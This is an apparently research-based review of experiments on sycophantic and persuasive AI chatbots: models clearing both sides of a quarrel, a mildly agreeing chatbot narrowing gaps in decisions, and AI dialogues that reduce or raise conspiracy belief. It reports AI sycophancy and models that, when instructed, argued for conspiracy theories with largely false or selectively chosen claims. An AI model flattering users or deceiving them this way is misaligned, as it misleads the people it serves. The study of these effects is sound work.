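Cheng's experiments are more informative about how developers should design assistants than about whether people should use them. The researchers gave ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversation histories from the experiment and found that both models endorsed users about as often as the agreeing chatbot did. The agreeing chatbot was therefore a fairly realistic stand-in for a commercial product. But a developer who wanted to reduce sycophancy would hardly build something like the blaming chatbot, which was told to condemn every user. A chatbot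 that asked how the sister saw things would be a better comparison, and the difference would probably be smaller than a full point.

### Telling both people they are right

An assistant can easily tell both people in a quarrel that they were right, because they consult it in separate conversations. A friend who takes one person's side usually won't tell the other the same thing. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, introduced ELEPHANT, a set of tests that measures how far models protect a user's self-image. In a later version of that work, the researchers presented 11 models with moral conflicts from each side in turn. The models told both people that they were not in the wrong in 48% of conflicts.

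In one example, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went to a sports bar without making dinner. In the reversed version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out for a much-needed night with coworkers. Forum readers had sided with the original writer in each conflict, so a model that shared their view would clear the teenager and blame the mother. If either of them was at fault, a model that clears both has given them incompatible answers.

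Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on newer models with 1,000 conflicts. They ran it in the consumer apps, in May 2026, and through the programming interface that developers use to access the same models. The companies may add instructions and other features to the apps, and most research on sycophancy leaves the apps out.

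| Model | Cleared both people, in the app | Cleared both people, through the developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |

Of the four apps, ChatGPT did this most often, although in the developer figures its rate was similar to Claude's and far lower than DeepSeek's. The app results were fairly stable, since three repetitions of the same test gave the same outcome 91% of the time. They describe the products at one moment, though, and OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default model while the researchers were still collecting data.

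These rates don't distinguish a model that sides with whoever is asking from one that tends not to blame anyone. If a model cleared 70% of people at random, it would clear both sides in 49% of conflicts. A model that blamed everyone would score 0%, although its verdicts would be just as inconsistent. Researchers would also need to report how often each model blames both people to tell these tendencies apart. The reason makes little difference to the mother and the teenager, however, because each is still told that they did nothing wrong.

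Reasoning before answering may reduce this behavior. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, extended the test to DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons this way, and found less of it. Klem and Peters turned reasoning off or kept it low where they could, so people who use an app's reasoning mode might see lower rates than those in the table.

If both people in a quarrel consult an assistant and both hear that they were right, each may become less willing to apologize, and their accounts of the quarrel may grow further apart. That would resemble polarization on a very small scale. This is an inference, because participants in Cheng's experiment on real quarrels discussed only their own side, and the other person in each quarrel was not questioned.

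### From one quarrel to a moral attitude

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people judged their own behavior more favorably after talking with a chatbot that agreed with them than after talking with one that blamed them. Cheng and colleagues describe this as a rise in people's conviction that they were right, but participants rated how right or wrong their behavior was, not how certain they were.

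A more favorable judgment is also not necessarily a more extreme one. A person who would have rated their behavior 2 but rates it 4 after a sympathetic conversation has moved to the midpoint of the scale. In the imagined quarrels, the average rating was about 3.3 in the blaming group and 5.3 in the agreeing group. These averages are on opposite sides of the midpoint, so the groups differed mainly in whether people judged their behavior favorably or unfavorably.

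Judging one's own conduct more favorably could even make a general moral attitude less extreme. The woman in the earlier example thinks it wrong to lie to friends but lied to one last week. If an assistant convinces her that the lie was justified, she might decide that lying to friends is not so bad, and so become less extreme about lying. Or she might decide that friends who pry deserve to be lied to, and become more extreme about prying. Her general attitudes might also stay the same, so a higher rating of her own behavior doesn't show whether or how they changed.

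The size of Cheng's effect is also a poor guide to how much a chatbot would change views on abortion or assisted dying. In Rathje's first experiment, the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots differed in their effect on extremity by the equivalent of about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. In Cheng's experiment on real quarrels, the two chatbots differed by about a full point in their effect on how right people thought they had been. Cheng's blaming chatbot had much harsher instructions than Rathje's disagreeing one, which could explain part of the gap. People have also had years to settle their views on abortion, but may have heard little argument about a personal quarrel, such as whether they should have invited their brother to a party.

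Researchers could connect the two kinds of judgment by asking the same people for both, once before a conversation and once after. The woman would rate how wrong it is to lie to a friend, how sure she is of that, and how right she was to lie last week. If only the last rating rose, the assistant would have changed her judgment of her own lie but not her moral attitude toward lying.

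## Why did an ordinary, mildly agreeing chatbot make choices less extreme?

Most of the agreeing chatbots in the experiments on politics and quarrels had instructions to take the user's side. To study an ordinary assistant, Conlon and Schwardmann also set up a chatbot to resemble ChatGPT and compared its users' decisions with decisions people made without a chat. The chatbot favored the user's side in most tasks, but people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than they would have been without it.

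### Thirty decisions and a three-minute chat

In March 2026, 1,510 US adults each faced ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. Conlon and Schwardmann took all 30 from an earlier study by other economists to avoid picking tasks to suit a hypothesis. The decisions included forecasting a company's earnings, splitting savings between a bank account and a stock fund, and dividing money with a stranger. Most involved real money, and participants knew the researchers would carry out one of their decisions.

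After reading about a decision, participants clicked one of two buttons to show which way they were leaning. In the dictator game, where people share money with a stranger, the options were "Send little or nothing" and "Send a substantial amount". The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without a chat, after talking with the default chatbot, or after talking with a more sycophantic one. Every participant made at least three decisions in each condition.

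Both chatbots had instructions to be friendly and keep replies to about two sentences. The more sycophantic one had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. About half of the chats used GPT-4o and half used GPT-5.2. Each chat began with a ready-made message describing the decision and the participant's leaning. Participants could edit this message, but 86% sent it unchanged. Chats lasted three minutes on average, and participants wrote about 80 words and the chatbot about 165.

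Conlon and Schwardmann classed eight of the 30 decisions as moral.

| Decision | What participants had to choose |
|---|---|
| Dictator game | How much of $3 to send to a stranger, who gets double that amount unless it is lost (a 10% chance) |
| Redistribution | How much of a contest winner's $3 to give to the loser, given a 25% chance that a coin flip decided the contest |
| Group fund | How much of $3 to put into a fund that grows by 20% before three people share it equally |
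| Prisoner's dilemma | Whether to cooperate with a stranger, for $4 each if both do, or defect and get $8 if the other cooperates |
| Financial advice | Whether to reveal an investment's poor quality to a customer, when the adviser earns more if the customer overrates it |
| Carbon offset | The smallest payment they would accept in place of an offset for one metric ton of CO₂ |
| Health program | How much the government should spend, up to $1 million, to save 100 people from a month's illness |
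| Economic policy | How strongly to support a law that raises every household's income by $5,000 but causes 10% inflation |

The carbon offset task contained a mistake. Someone who values the offset should want a large payment to give it up, but the button for needing a smaller payment described this as "valuing the offset more". Participants seem to have followed the button's wording, since those whose chats showed the least concern for the environment asked for $4.18 on average, while those whose chats showed the most asked for $1.61. If people consistently read the scale in reverse, the two leanings can still be compared. Leaving the task out also made the main result slightly larger, so the mistake did not produce it.

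### How much the gap narrowed

Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarization as the gap between the average choices of people with opposite leanings. Because some choices were in dollars and others in percentages or hours, they expressed each gap in standard deviations, which measure how widely choices varied among people who had no chat. Suppose one standard deviation in the dictator game were $1. A gap of 1.03 would then mean that people who leaned toward sending a lot sent $1.03 more on average than people who leaned toward sending little.

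| Condition | Gap between the two leanings | Difference from no chat |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | 1.03 | n/a |
| Default chatbot | 0.81 | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | about 1.00 | −0.03 |

The default chatbot narrowed the gap between the two sides by about a fifth. Each side moved toward the other by a similar amount, so a general push toward something like generosity or caution can't explain the result. The small difference between the more sycophantic chatbot and no chat could be due to chance.

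The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. The narrowing was at least marginally significant in ten of them, whereas chance alone would produce one or two such results. The only task with a comparable sign of polarization was about how much people would pay for coffee. The effect was about the same in people's first five decisions as in their last five, so it is unlikely that the default chatbot moderated people only because it seemed critical after the more sycophantic one.

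The figure of 0.22 may exaggerate the effect, because three of the tasks offered only two options, such as cooperating or defecting. Changing one's mind on such a task counts as a move across the whole scale, but leaning more strongly toward the same option doesn't register at all. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these choices with ratings of how sure people were about the right option, the average narrowing fell to about 0.14 standard deviations.

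A narrower gap also doesn't mean that most people became more moderate. Suppose ten people lean toward sending a lot in the dictator game, and each would send $2 without a chat. If eight send $2.20 after a chat and the other two change their minds and send 50 cents, the average falls to $1.86, even though most moved further in the direction they already leaned. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded which way people leaned before the chat but not how much they planned to send, so they couldn't count how many people moved each way.

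### The moral decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann write that depolarization occurred in moral and non-moral tasks alike, but the evidence for the moral tasks is weaker than that suggests. In an analysis that uses certainty ratings for the two-option tasks, the default chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.07 standard deviations in moral tasks and 0.16 in the others. Chance could explain the difference between these figures, but it could also explain the whole effect in moral tasks, where the margin of error runs from a narrowing of about 0.21 to a widening of about 0.07.

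The more sycophantic chatbot may have pushed some people further in the eight moral tasks. In six of them, the researchers coded the more generous, cooperative or honest option as the higher one. Across all eight, people who leaned toward the higher option went 0.14 standard deviations further after the more sycophantic chat than without a chat, a statistically significant difference. People who leaned the other way also moved slightly toward the higher option, so the gap between the two groups did not grow reliably. The 0.14 shift is the experiment's clearest hint that agreement can strengthen a moral leaning, but it is one of dozens of estimates for different kinds of task, and some of those will look significant by chance.

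In a later experiment with more money at stake, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked just over 400 people how they would split a £97 lottery prize with a malaria charity. Some talked it over with ChatGPT-5.5 first, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The chatbot affirmed people's plans in 87% of chats, and the human advisers did so in 47%. Average donations were £25.80 after talking with the chatbot, £28.30 after talking with a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance. Agreement evidently didn't make people much more selfish or more generous overall. But the average could stay about the same even if people who planned to give a lot and people who planned to give little moved further apart, and Maier and colleagues did not report whether this happened.

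### Surer, but not further apart

The default chatbot brought people's decisions closer together but also made people more certain of them. After each choice, participants rated how sure they were that it was within a small margin of the best one for them. On tasks without a correct answer, certainty was 0.12 standard deviations higher after a default chat than without a chat, and 0.19 higher after a more sycophantic chat.

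Part of the increase in certainty was justified. On the seven tasks with correct answers, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a chat with the default chatbot. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty on these tasks by at least as much, but its effect on accuracy was less robust, disappearing in one of the two analyses.

Participants also rated how sure they were about which side of a dividing line the right answer was on. In the dictator game, for example, the line was $1.50. A more sycophantic chat made people more confident in the side they had first leaned toward, which widened the gap in confidence between people with opposite leanings by 0.12 standard deviations. The default chatbot did not widen this gap. Strong agreement therefore made people surer of their leaning without making their choices more extreme, which is roughly what the models of a rational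 listener predict.

### Why a slanted case can still moderate

Few researchers expected these results. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Of these, 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push choices further apart. A smaller group of 110 made predictions for individual tasks and, on average, expected about twice as much polarization in moral tasks as in the others.

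Conlon and Schwardmann hypothesize that the chatbot raised considerations people had neglected, and that these outweighed the effect of its agreement. Someone who leans toward keeping the money has probably thought of reasons to keep it, but may not have thought much about how a gift would double. An argument for giving is therefore more likely to be new to them than another argument for keeping.

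The same counting that explains polarization in a group can also explain this result. Suppose a woman knows four reasons to keep her money and one to send it. A chatbot gives her five reasons to keep it and three to send it, close to the default chatbot's average of 62% supporting arguments. If she already knew four of the chatbot's reasons to keep it but none of its reasons to send it, she ends up with five reasons to keep it and four to send it. Her reasons are now more evenly balanced than before, even though most of the chatbot's arguments supported her side.

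One of the published conversations shows a similar process. A participant leaned toward putting little into the group fund. The default chatbot agreed that holding back was tempting, but pointed out that if everyone held back, everyone would end up with less. It also calculated that contributing nothing would earn this participant the most, and suggested 40–50% as a compromise. The participant put in $1.61 of the $3. The more sycophantic chatbot praised the instincts of another participant with the same leaning, who put in nothing. These two chats were hand-picked, so they illustrate the explanation but don't test it.

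Suggesting a middle amount could also narrow the gap without any new argument. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, ChatGPT-5.5 suggested an amount in 64% of its chats, and its suggestions averaged about £37 of the £97. A suggestion of £37 could lead someone who planned to give nothing to give more, and someone who planned to give everything to give less. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it adapted to the people it was advising.

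Conlon and Schwardmann mention two other ways a mildly agreeing chatbot might moderate people. Some validation may make users more willing to listen to the objections that follow. Users may also have learned to discount an assistant's praise, much as employers discount good grades if every student gets them. People who used AI at least weekly depolarized more than people who used it less, which fits the second idea. However, people who named sycophancy as a drawback of AI should have been the most ready to discount its praise, but they depolarized no more than those who didn't name it.

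The arguments seem to have mattered more than the tone. The share of supporting arguments in a chat predicted people's choices better than how much the chatbot agreed with them, and flattery was the weakest predictor of the three. That fits Rathje's finding that one-sided facts, not validation, made political attitudes more extreme. The link with people's choices is only a correlation, because the researchers did not vary arguments and flattery separately. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an unfinished experiment at MIT that adjusts both flattery and how far a factual answer shifts toward the user's belief.

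### Annoyance, extra time and careless answers

The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap much less than the default one did. This is evidence against the explanation that people moved away from their leaning because the flattery annoyed them, rather than because of the chatbot's arguments. If annoyance were the cause, more flattery should have narrowed the gap more. About a tenth of the experts had predicted a backfire of this kind.

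Careless answers could also make choices look more moderate. Someone who would have sent the full $3 can only send less by mistake. But in most tasks, people's choices without a chat were far from the ends of the scale. Carelessness should also have made people less accurate on the tasks with correct answers, but the default chatbot made them more accurate.

The effect of three extra minutes of thought is harder to rule out. Conlon and Schwardmann found no more depolarization in tasks that people spent longer on, but those tasks may have differed in other ways. The more sycophantic chats lasted just as long and did not reliably narrow the gap, so time alone does not guarantee moderation. But time to think might have moderated people in both kinds of chat, and the extra agreement might have canceled that effect in the more sycophantic ones. To separate the effect of thinking from that of the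 chatbot, the experiment would have needed a group that spent three minutes writing down reasons without a chatbot.

### How one-sided would a chatbot have to be?

The more sycophantic chatbot raised the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77%, and most of the moderation disappeared. Across tasks and both chatbots, each additional percentage point of supporting arguments shifted the effect by 0.011 standard deviations toward polarization. The two chatbots averaged about 70% supporting arguments and narrowed the gap by about 0.12 standard deviations. At 0.011 per point, offsetting that would take about 11 more points, so the moderation should disappear completely at roughly 80% supporting arguments.

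At that level, a chatbot would give four supporting arguments for every opposing one, while the default chatbot gave about five for every three. This calculation is illustrative, not a safety threshold. The margin of error in the slope alone is consistent with a break-even point from about 77% to 94%, and the true relationship may not be a straight line. The arguments in a chat also depend partly on the user, since someone who is already wavering may ask about the other side. To reduce this problem, Conlon and Schwardmann also rated the chatbot's first reply to the ready-made message on its own, and still found less depolarization where that reply was more one-sided.

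The break-even point may also depend on the model. With the extra instruction to support people's leanings, GPT-4o still narrowed the gap by about 0.09 standard deviations, but GPT-5.2 did not narrow it. Without that instruction, GPT-5.2 narrowed the gap at least as much as GPT-4o did. GPT-5.2, the newer model, may have followed both sets of instructions more closely. The default chatbot's slant was typical of the 54 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, but adding one sentence to its instructions brought the slant close to the estimated break-even point.

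### Leanings that were minutes old

Participants formed their leanings a few minutes before the chat, about situations that most of them had never faced. Arguments that people have overlooked should have the most effect on such new leanings. People with long-held views on abortion already know the main arguments on both sides, so a chatbot would probably change their attitudes less. The experiment can't show whether that change would make their attitudes more or less extreme.

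The opening message may also have encouraged balance by describing the participant as "leaning" one way. That wording suggests someone who has not decided and might welcome both sides. If a user instead wrote that abortion is murder, an assistant might raise more objections, or it might avoid the dispute and help the user argue the case more forcefully. The 62% figure comes from people who presented themselves as undecided, so the share could be quite different for people who state a firm view.

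Most of the moral tasks also set a person's own gain against someone else's. A participant who wants to keep $3 probably already accepts that generosity is good, and may only need a reminder that the gift will double. By contrast, people who disagree about assisted dying each have moral reasons for their position. The redistribution task is closer to that kind of dispute because participants divided other people's money and had to weigh effort against luck, but they had not spent years defending a view about the contest.

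The experiment measured choices, and people can change a choice without changing a moral attitude. A woman might send less because the chatbot reminded her that the money could get lost, while still believing just as strongly that people should be generous. Conlon and Schwardmann did not ask how much participants saw each decision as a matter of right and wrong, so we can't tell from their results whether people with strong moral convictions responded differently. They say sycophancy may have stronger effects on matters tied to identity or self-image, such as politics and personal conflicts.

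The stakes were small, usually a few dollars, and a participant who cares little about the outcome may be easy to sway. Larger stakes might make people listen more carefully, or make them more eager for an excuse to do what they already want.

The chats were also much shorter than many real conversations. In a longer one, the chatbot might run out of new objections while the user kept repeating their view, and in the older experiments repetition alone could make attitudes more extreme. Repeated use might also change whom people ask for advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week study in which 1,364 people discussed personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used none. The gap between people's willingness to seek advice from friends and family and their willingness to seek it from AI was 0.37 points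 smaller, on a seven-point scale, with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. If an assistant gradually replaces friends who would have disagreed, the user could hear fewer objections overall, even if each chat includes some.

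## Do people moderate their views when an AI argues against them?

People usually move somewhat toward the other side when an AI argues against their views. The shifts are large for conspiracy theories and small for most political opinions. The evidence on moral attitudes is limited.

Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that their default chatbot moderated people's choices by raising considerations they had overlooked. A chatbot that argues only against the user should raise more of these, so experiments with such chatbots better show how much counterarguments alone can moderate people's views.

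### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Much of this research builds on two experiments in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Many psychologists thought that conspiracy theories meet a need, such as certainty or control, and that evidence would therefore do little to change believers' minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier attempts to persuade them had failed because people believe the same theory for different reasons, and a standard rebuttal may not address the ones that convinced a particular person.

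Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they found convincing. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed this into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded people who rated it below 50 and randomly assigned the rest to talk with the model about either their theory or an unrelated subject. For the first group, the researchers gave the model the participant's explanation and rating and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" the participant that the theory was wrong. After three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes, participants rated the statement again. They knew they were talking with an AI.

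In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had discussed their theory than among people who had discussed something else. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. After the first experiment's conversations, 27% of those who had discussed their theory rated it below 50, compared with 2% of the comparison group. The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no sign that belief had risen again. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but the estimated effect was still 12.7 points if all of them were assumed to have returned to their original beliefs.

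The conversations had less effect on people who cared most about their theory. Among those who rated it as extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by about 6 points, though the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 11 points. Conversations may also have less effect on moral attitudes, which are often important to the people who hold them.

These figures are less certain than the effect itself because they come from the original article, whose data contained errors. In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the article, issued an expression of concern. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the article and the analysis code applied the screening rules differently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data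 with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. They still report that belief fell by about 20% of its starting level and that the effect lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments.

### Facts or rapport?

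Follow-up studies suggest that the facts a chatbot offers do more to change people's minds than the feeling of being heard by someone patient and friendly. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people and found that most of the changes made little difference to the effect. Rand described one such result in Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024), saying that the conversations worked as well when the AI gave facts without trying to build rapport. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach, although people are not always good judges of what changed their minds.

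*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that talking with an AI weakened participants' belief in conspiracy theories even when they thought they were talking with a human. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on people thinking an AI is impartial.

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested whether appealing to people's values would make a chatbot more persuasive. They recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 US presidential election. One chatbot focused its arguments on information about the claim, and another tailored them to the participant's values. Both reduced confidence in the claim more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. The difference between the two chatbots was not significant. Confidence fell most among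 those who had been surest of the fraud, though they also had the most room to change.

Rathje's comparison of facts with validation had a similar result, so facts seem to influence users more than friendliness does, whether the chatbot supports or opposes their view.

### The same method in reverse

A chatbot can strengthen people's belief in a conspiracy theory as well as weaken it. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. In an experiment with 814 people, standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against. The two effects were statistically indistinguishable in size.

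A later experiment with 1,272 people used four newer models and explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence. Three of the models mostly followed their instructions.

| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it | Share of claims that were false when told to argue for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
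| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |

GPT-5.2 was the exception. When told to argue for a theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in 63%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people the model was told to persuade.

GPT-4o could also raise belief in a theory without making false claims. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told it to use only accurate arguments. It failed to support the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, often because the accurate facts it presented led it to argue against the theory. In the rest, it still raised belief about two thirds as much as it had without the instruction. It could do this by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context, much as the chatbot in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues misled users with true reports.

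The increases in belief were easy to undo. When the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them and a second conversation corrected its false claims, belief fell below its starting level. Participants' willingness to support a theory publicly changed less than their belief in it. After the AI argued against a theory, the share who said they would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude, Grok or Gemini argued for a theory, that share rose by less than 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories even when it was supposed to support them, the share fell by 21 points.

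If a chatbot can move people about as far toward a false claim as away from it, then becoming more moderate after hearing counterarguments shows only that someone moved in the direction the chatbot argued, not that they reasoned well. The experiments provide less evidence about agreement. Participants started out unsure, so an AI that argued for a theory was persuading undecided people rather than supporting believers. Costello and colleagues leave the effect on committed believers to later research.

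### Political opinions move less

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 tried to change people's views on immigration (1,862 people) and on the place of teachers' personal political and social views in schools (1,819 people). Some participants read a single general message. Others read a message written for someone with their background and beliefs, or had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued with them. A fourth group had a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from therapy in which the interviewer helps people find their own reasons to change rather than giving them arguments.

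Most versions moved opinions toward the other side by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, or about 0.15 to 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. Tailored messages and direct conversations did no better than the general message, although the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about two percentage points. The motivational interview was often the weakest version, and it had no reliable effect on opinions about immigration. It was the only version that gave people no new arguments, which again suggests that content matters most.

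Rathje's disagreeing chatbot had an effect of similar size, as did GPT-4 in the experiment where it weakened attitudes but did not strengthen them.

The effects on conspiracy beliefs were roughly three to seven times as large as those Argyle and colleagues found. Part of the gap may come from the measure. Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked about the exact claim the AI had just attacked, while Argyle and colleagues averaged three questions about policy, such as whether the government should spend more on border security. The messages in Argyle's study were also tailored to the participant's traits and general beliefs, whereas the conspiracy chatbot answered the specific evidence that had convinced the participant. Policy opinions probably also depend less on any single fact, because a person who learns that one argument for stricter border controls is wrong may have several others.

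A person can also move toward the other side without becoming more moderate, for example by going from 5 to 3 on a seven-point scale, where both are one point from the midpoint. Shifts as small as Argyle's averages would seldom take people that far, but the larger shifts in the conspiracy experiments could.

In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) compared hearing the other side from a chatbot with having to argue it oneself. Most of the 527 Americans in the experiment argued with a chatbot about subjects such as voting by mail and oil drilling. They had to either defend their own view or play devil's advocate against it, and the chatbot always took the side they weren't arguing. In some conversations it debated to win, and in others it discussed the issue collaboratively.

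People who defended their own view against the chatbot moved further toward the other side than people who played devil's advocate, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Earlier work on classroom debates had suggested the opposite. One likely reason for the result is that devil's advocates have to come up with the opposing arguments on their own, while the chatbot supplies fluent arguments for what they already believe.

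People who defended their own view to the chatbot also moved about 0.43 standard deviations further than people who defended it in an essay, but only 58 people wrote essays, and they were split between the two sides. For people defending their own view, the debating chatbot and the collaborative one had similar effects on feelings toward political opponents, so sharp disagreement did not backfire.

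### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all of these experiments, people had a conversation mostly about one issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a setting closer to everyday use. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point after eight weeks, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

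The most obvious explanation is that the topic seldom came up. Zu found that few conversations with ChatGPT are political, and a single policy would account for a small part of those. Eight weeks of ordinary use could therefore contain less argument about the policy than one conversation devoted to it. People may also pay less attention to passing remarks than to an open attempt to persuade, even when they see the same amount of each.

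The 21-point figure is far above the 2.5 to 4 points that Argyle found. People may have firmer opinions about immigration than about the policy Velez and colleagues chose, and newer models may argue better than GPT-4 did. Results this far apart are a reason not to treat any one number as the size of AI's persuasive effect.

The covert result suggests that agreeing assistants may have much less effect in everyday use than in the laboratory, if their everyday support comes in occasional remarks. A ten-minute conversation in which an assistant supports someone's view of gun control is as concentrated as Velez's open conversation. This is an inference from a chatbot that opposed its users, and people may respond differently to remarks they welcome. People who return to the same moral question every evening also receive much more support than the average user.

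### Less extreme or less hostile?

Two people can hold similar opinions and still despise each other, so political scientists distinguish the distance between people's positions from affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own side than toward the other. A chatbot can change one of these without changing the other.

In Argyle's experiments, people moved closer to their opponents on the issue but mostly did not come to see them as more reasonable or more deserving of respect. The exception was the conversations about schools, which increased respect. Argyle and colleagues suggest this was because the AI's arguments about schools often appealed to tolerance, which includes respecting people with other views.

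Kim and colleagues found the opposite combination in their experiment with chatbots that posed as Democrats or Republicans. People's own positions hardly changed, but their feelings toward the parties did. Participants rated their warmth toward each party from 0 to 100, and the average gap between the two ratings was 47.5 points before the conversation. The table compares each chatbot with one that shared both the participant's party and their opinion.

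| Chatbot | Difference in the warmth gap | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 | Warmer toward the other party |
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 | Cooler toward their own party |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 | Warmer toward the other party |

The last result is doubtful, because it disappeared when the researchers counted only people who had correctly recognized the chatbot's position. The largest reduction in hostility came from a chatbot that agreed with the user while speaking for the other party. This suggests that agreement can reduce hostility when it comes from someone the user expected to be an opponent. An ordinary assistant doesn't belong to a party, so it can create this surprise only by describing opponents who share some of the user's views.

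The chatbot from the participant's own party narrowed the gap by making people like their own side less, which some people would not consider an improvement. At least four weeks later, the differences in warmth had disappeared.

In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, opinions and feelings improved together. After people defended their own view against the chatbot, the gap between their feelings toward fellow partisans and toward opponents shrank by about 0.3 standard deviations. But although they felt better about opponents, their support for democratic norms fell compared with that of people who had written an essay.

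Correcting a false belief may reduce hostility most directly when the belief is an accusation. In *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, Rand describes an experiment with 1,224 US adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against the theory, and belief in it fell substantially. Opinions of Jews also improved among participants who had viewed them unfavorably. If someone dislikes a group partly because of something they think it did, learning that it didn't removes a reason for the dislike. In a dispute over immigration policy, there is usually no single claim whose correction would have that effect.

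### Judgments of right and wrong

An experiment in Hong Kong, reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), tested moral judgments more directly. Fifty-three young adults rated the immorality of various events, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Each participant then discussed four events with a chatbot that tried to change their judgment and four with one that kept to subjects unrelated to morality.

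The persuasive chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale. If someone had rated an event above 5, it argued for leniency, and if they had rated it below 5, it argued that the event was worse than they thought. Participants rated the events again right after the conversations, and 47 of them rated the events once more about two weeks later.

| What the chatbot did | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
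|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Argued for a stricter judgment | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Avoided moral subjects | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

On average, harsh judgments moved half a point toward the midpoint and lenient ones more than a point. Both changes were still there two weeks later. Opinions about how severely to punish the wrongdoer did not change consistently.

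With so few people, a handful can determine the result. The stricter judgments rose by 1.25 points on average among 26 people, and four people who each moved four points would account for about half of that. Statistically significant estimates from small studies also tend to be too high, because these studies can usually detect an effect only when it comes out large. Teng and colleagues chose their sample size assuming the effects would be large. At the two-week follow-up, the overall difference between the two chatbots only just reached significance, after the researchers removed two outliers.

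The way they sorted the ratings creates another problem. People rarely give the same rating twice, and an unusually harsh rating tends to be followed by a milder one. On average, ratings above 5 will therefore tend to fall the next time, and ratings below 5 will tend to rise, even if nobody has argued about the events. In the comparison condition, high and low ratings were mixed together, so these movements would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but a larger study could deal with it more simply by comparing harsh judgments across conditions.

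The paper also describes the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks. The changes between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude only that the effect did not fade.

Although the size of the effect is uncertain, people's views moved in the direction the chatbot argued, as they did with conspiracy theories. The same people became more lenient about some events and stricter about others. A chatbot with the opposite instructions, to make harsh judgments harsher, might have made people more extreme, but Teng and colleagues did not test one.

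### When facts do not settle the dispute

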